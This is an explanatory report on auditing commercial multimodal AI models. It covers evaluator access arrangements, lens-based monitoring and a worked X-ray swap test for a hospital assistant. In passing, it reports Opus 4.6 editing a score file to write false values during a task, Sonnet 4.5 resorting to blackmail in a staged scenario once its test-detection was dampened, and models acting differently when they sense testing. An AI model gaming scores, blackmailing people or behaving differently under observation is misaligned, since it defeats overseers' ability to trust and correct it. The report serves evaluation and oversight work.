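Access to output probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries a tester needs. If a model answers "green" 60% of the time, a tester needs about 370 repeats to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. One query is enough if it returns probabilities, unless the model reasons in writing before answering. The probability then depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the tester still has to repeat the query.

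Many services show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a planted cue that is missing from the summary may still have appeared in the full reasoning. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. To test whether the written reasoning led to the answer, the tester also has to edit it and let the model continue, which not every service allows.

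The distinction between reading and altering activations is less strict than the table suggests. Fitting a Jacobian lens requires gradients, and therefore access to the weights, but applying a finished lens requires only activations and the model's vocabulary matrix. A developer could fit the lens and give it to an auditor. The developer could also run the auditor's patching experiments on its own machines, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's code.

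### Why results from open models may not carry over

A deployed system contains more than a model, so its behavior doesn't depend on the model's weights alone. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made this point about AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, and better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

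The software around a model processes an image before the model receives it. Suppose an X-ray is 3,000 pixels wide and shows a fracture line 4 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the image to 336 pixels, the line becomes less than half a pixel wide and is effectively lost. A zoom tool that crops the original file can recover it. The same model could therefore miss the fracture in a researcher's test that lacks the tool, but find it in a product that includes it.

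Another difference is that a company that builds an application usually adds its own prompt, which users don't see. In open models, small changes in prompt wording have had large effects on the answers and the route visual information took. A service may also send requests to different models depending on length or difficulty, so a tester's short questions and a doctor's long ones might not reach the same model. And a developer can replace a model without changing its name.

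Developers seldom disclose the model's own design either, so a tester can't tell whether a commercial system has a single gate like Chameleon's.

Some findings seem to hold across designs. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built a Jacobian lens for multimodal models that reads both the vision encoder and the language model. In all the models they tested, which covered several sizes and families, concepts from the image were readable, the question changed which concepts were most readable, and swapping a concept inside the model could change answers on more than one task. However, the models organised this processing differently. A claim about what a model can do with an image is therefore more likely to transfer to another model than a claim about a specific layer, such as layer 20. All the models tested were open, so the evidence for commercial ones is indirect.

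Huang and Wang also followed one model through training. Concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to select the one the question asked about. If other models learn in the same order, a lightly trained open model may fail to use content that a more thoroughly trained commercial model does use. Testers should therefore be particularly slow to extend the finding that a model "has the information but doesn't use it" to newer systems.

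### A test of transfer

A mechanism found in an open model can supply a prediction about a deployed one, which a tester can check with ordinary queries:

1. Confirm in the open model that altering the mechanism changes the behaviour.
2. Write down what the mechanism predicts the deployed system will do on a set of new cases.
3. Write down what the most plausible rival explanation predicts for the same cases. If the predictions agree, find other cases.
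4. Fix the number of cases and the scoring before sending any queries.
5. Run the cases several times, and publish the result even if the prediction fails.

The lamp test suggests one such mechanism, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B used evidence in its visual tokens when forced to choose between two objects but not when answering yes or no. Suppose a deployed system wrongly says "yes" when asked whether an absent object is present in each of 60 images. The tester then asks, for each image, whether it shows the absent object or one that is there. If this mechanism caused the errors, the system should choose correctly nearly 60 times. If it can't make out what is in these images, it should choose correctly about 30 times by guessing.

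The tester should also repeat the yes-or-no question on the same 60 images. The system got these images wrong once, and if its answers vary, it will get some of them right the second time whatever the question format.

A score of 55 would be good evidence that the system can extract the relevant information from the image. It wouldn't show that the information is in the visual tokens over the object, or that it goes unused at the same stage as in LLaVA, because any other source of a bias towards "yes" would produce the same score. The prediction tests a consequence of the mechanism, so confirming it is stronger evidence for the mechanism when fewer other explanations have the same consequence.

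Vankadaru and DuTell came close to this when they repeated their blur test on three commercial models, but the finding that carried over was a behavioural rule. We can't tell from queries whether those models also rely on a small set of attention heads to follow the image.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The deployed model may lack the mechanism, or a zoom tool may have prevented the predicted error. If the developer offers the same model without tools or added prompts, running the test on that version as well would distinguish between these explanations.

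### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access to commercial models during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

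In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement at length, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add their own terms:

| Evaluator | Access at OpenAI | Purpose |
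|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; models, training checkpoints, relevant training data | Whether models try to subvert their own controls |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers analyse model internals | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| METR | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests missed |
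| Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning, internal evaluations | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |

None of these purposes is to find out how a model uses images. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first published assessment from inside Anthropic, is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Some of the access would still be enough to study how models use images. Goodfire's researchers work with model internals, which lenses, probes and patching require, and an evaluator with only query access could run an image-swap test in a day or two.

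Outsiders might not be able to check the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can ask for more access as it goes and will report what OpenAI granted and refused. For a visual test, an evaluator would want permission to publish at least the cases and the counts, since others couldn't repeat the test if they had only the conclusion that the model "relies on the image".

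Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Access to messages matters less for image tests than for judging a company's safety practices. But talking to engineers would help a great deal, because they know how the product resizes images and when it calls a zoom tool.

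Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for evaluators to work inside a company, because testing only the finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in development. But a hospital needs to know about the finished product, with all its added software, and an evaluator can't learn enough about that by studying only training checkpoints.

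System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, can fill the gap only if they also give visual benchmark scores with the images removed or swapped.

### Running a lens in production

Anthropic has applied the Jacobian lens to several of its production models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Its 2026 paper, *A global workspace in language models*, describes a scenario from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 in which the model was tasked with improving a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As the model wrote the false values, the lens returned "manipulation". So a developer can use a lens to audit a commercial model, but this test was on text and did not involve monitoring users' images.

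The cost of a permanent monitor depends mostly on how many words it checks. Let $d$ be the length of the model's vectors, $L$ its number of layers and $V$ the size of its vocabulary. Processing one token takes roughly $24Ld^2$ arithmetic operations. Applying the lens to that token takes $2d^2 + 2dV$ per layer, so reading $K$ layers adds this share to the model's own work:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{K(2d^2 + 2dV)}{24Ld^2} = \frac{K(d + V)}{12Ld}$$

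For GPT-2 medium, a small text model with 24 layers, vectors of length 1,024 and about 50,000 vocabulary entries, reading one layer adds 17% to the compute and reading five adds 87%. The relative increase is smaller for a large model. With 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, reading five layers adds about 9%.

A monitor can avoid most of this overhead by checking a fixed list of $C$ words, whose directions can be computed in advance. This reduces the overhead to $KC/(12Ld)$. Checking a thousand words at five layers then adds 1.7% in GPT-2 medium and less than 0.1% in the large model. In timings on GPT-2 medium, the minimum overhead is about 1.2%, because even a short list requires starting extra operations on the graphics processor.

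These measurements cover tokens the model writes. Visual tokens go through the same layers, so monitoring them should add about the same relative overhead, but nobody seems to have timed it. A monitor that reads all 1,120 visual tokens of a detailed image also has 1,120 chances per layer to raise a false alarm.

If the monitor turns its scores into probabilities over only the listed words, those probabilities must sum to one, so some word will look likely even when the image contains nothing on the list. Using the raw scores, with a threshold set on ordinary images, avoids this error.

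The lens has to be fitted only once. For GPT-2 medium, fitting it on 1,000 prompts took between six and seven hours on one modest processor. As first fitted, the lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word. It became competitive only after a multiple of the identity matrix was added, which in effect mixes in some of the logit lens. It is not known whether larger models need this correction.

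People who work with open models often don't need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offers lenses for 36 models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, has lenses for eight models with 4 to about 280 billion parameters, each fitted on 25 text prompts. For one of these models, it also has a lens that covers more than 13,000 words and phrases. Such a lens would help in medicine, where a tokenizer is likely to split terms such as "pneumothorax" into pieces.

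A lens fitted on text may not suit images, however. Huang and Wang fitted theirs on questions about images, and gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight so that the many image tokens wouldn't dominate the average. Even then, the lens ranked much the same words highest for different images. The names of objects ranked highest only after they subtracted the average vector for a set of ordinary photographs. Anyone who applies a published lens to X-rays should likewise subtract the average vector for a set of ordinary X-rays.

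### An audit with queries alone

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that receives a chest X-ray and the referring doctor's note, and answers whether there is fluid around the lungs. The hospital wants to know whether the answer depends on the X-ray. An auditor takes 400 past cases, one per patient. Radiologists have established that half the patients had fluid and half didn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

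The auditor runs every case twice on a copy of the system, away from live records. The first run uses the patient's own X-ray. The second keeps the note and question but uses another patient's X-ray from the same set, matched for sex, age group and camera angle. Without this matching, a man's note might appear with a woman's X-ray and reveal the test, and models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, but sometimes did after researchers turned off internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional".

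With the right X-ray, the assistant answers 312 cases correctly, or 78%. With another patient's, 252 of its answers are still correct for the original patient, or 63%. Between the runs, 90 correct answers became wrong and 30 wrong ones became correct, which gives a difference of $(90 - 30)/400 = 15$ percentage points. Because each case serves as its own comparison, the standard error depends on the 120 cases that changed:

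$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{90 + 30 - \frac{(90 - 30)^2}{400}} = \frac{\sqrt{111}}{400} \approx 0.026$$

The 95% interval is 15 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 to 20. Random variation in the assistant's answers would change about as many from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong, so it can't explain a difference this large. The X-ray therefore affects the answers.

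It would be a mistake to conclude that only 15% of answers depend on the X-ray, or that the remaining 63% come from the note. About half the replacement X-rays have the same correct answer as the original, and an assistant that read nothing but X-rays would still be right on most of those. Splitting the cases shows this:

| | Replacement has the same correct answer | Replacement has the opposite correct answer | All cases |
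|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Correct with own X-ray | 156 | 156 | 312 |
| Correct answers lost | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Correct answers gained | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Correct for the original patient after the swap | 159 | 93 | 252 |
| Expected if the assistant read only X-rays | 156 | 44 | 200 |
| Expected if it read only notes | 156 | 156 | 312 |

The first column is a control. Swapping in an X-ray with the same correct answer barely changed the score, so the swap itself did not hurt performance. In the second column, 93 answers still fit the original patient, compared with 44 for an assistant that ignored the notes and misread 22% of X-rays. The total of 252 is about halfway between the two extremes.

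So the note has a substantial influence when it conflicts with the X-ray. This test doesn't measure how much the note contributes when the two agree, as they do in most real cases. The influence isn't necessarily a fault, because a note that reads "follow-up of known fluid" is real evidence that a doctor would use too. But if the hospital bought the assistant to give an independent second reading, the assistant fails to provide one when it follows the note against the X-ray.

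A few more queries would narrow down the cause. The auditor can send the 93 X-rays again without their notes. If the assistant answers most of them correctly, it can read those X-rays and the notes led it to the wrong answers. If it doesn't, the problem is at least partly perception. The auditor can also read the explanations for the original 93 answers. Fluid blunts the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. If an explanation describes a blunted corner but the X-ray shows a sharp one, the explanation doesn't match the image.

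The hospital needs the developer's help to answer other questions. Checking whether the vectors contained the correct finding when the assistant gave the wrong answer requires applying a probe or lens to the activations. Finding where the note overrides the X-ray requires patching vectors between runs. A developer needs both tests to repair the assistant, but the hospital can decide whether to rely on it without them.

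### Repeating the audit after an update

The audit describes one version of one product, so the auditor needs a record that lets somebody else run it again:

- the model name and version that the service returned, the date, and the version of the hospital's own software
- all settings and every prompt the hospital controls, with the order of note and image
- the image files exactly as sent, with a checksum for each, and the list of which X-ray replaced which
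- every answer and explanation in full, with any zoomed crops the assistant used
- the scoring rules and the code for the analysis

The cases should stay private, and the contract should forbid the developer from training on them. Otherwise a later version might do well because it has learned these 400 notes.

The model may change without a new version number, so the hospital can also run 40 of the cases every week. It first has to run the same 40 several times in one day to learn how often the answers differ when the model hasn't changed. If one answer usually differs and one week eight do, the hospital should repeat the whole audit. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get planned updates authorised in advance, together with a protocol for testing each one. A swap test could be part of that protocol.

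Suppose an update raises accuracy with the right X-ray from 78% to 85%, and accuracy with the wrong one from 63% to 78%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy with the right X-ray would record an improvement and miss that the difference between the two had shrunk from 15 points to 7. If each difference has a margin of about 5 points, the change between them has a margin of about 7, so the fall of 8 points is only just larger than chance could easily produce. The auditor would want more cases before telling the hospital that the new version depends less on the X-ray.
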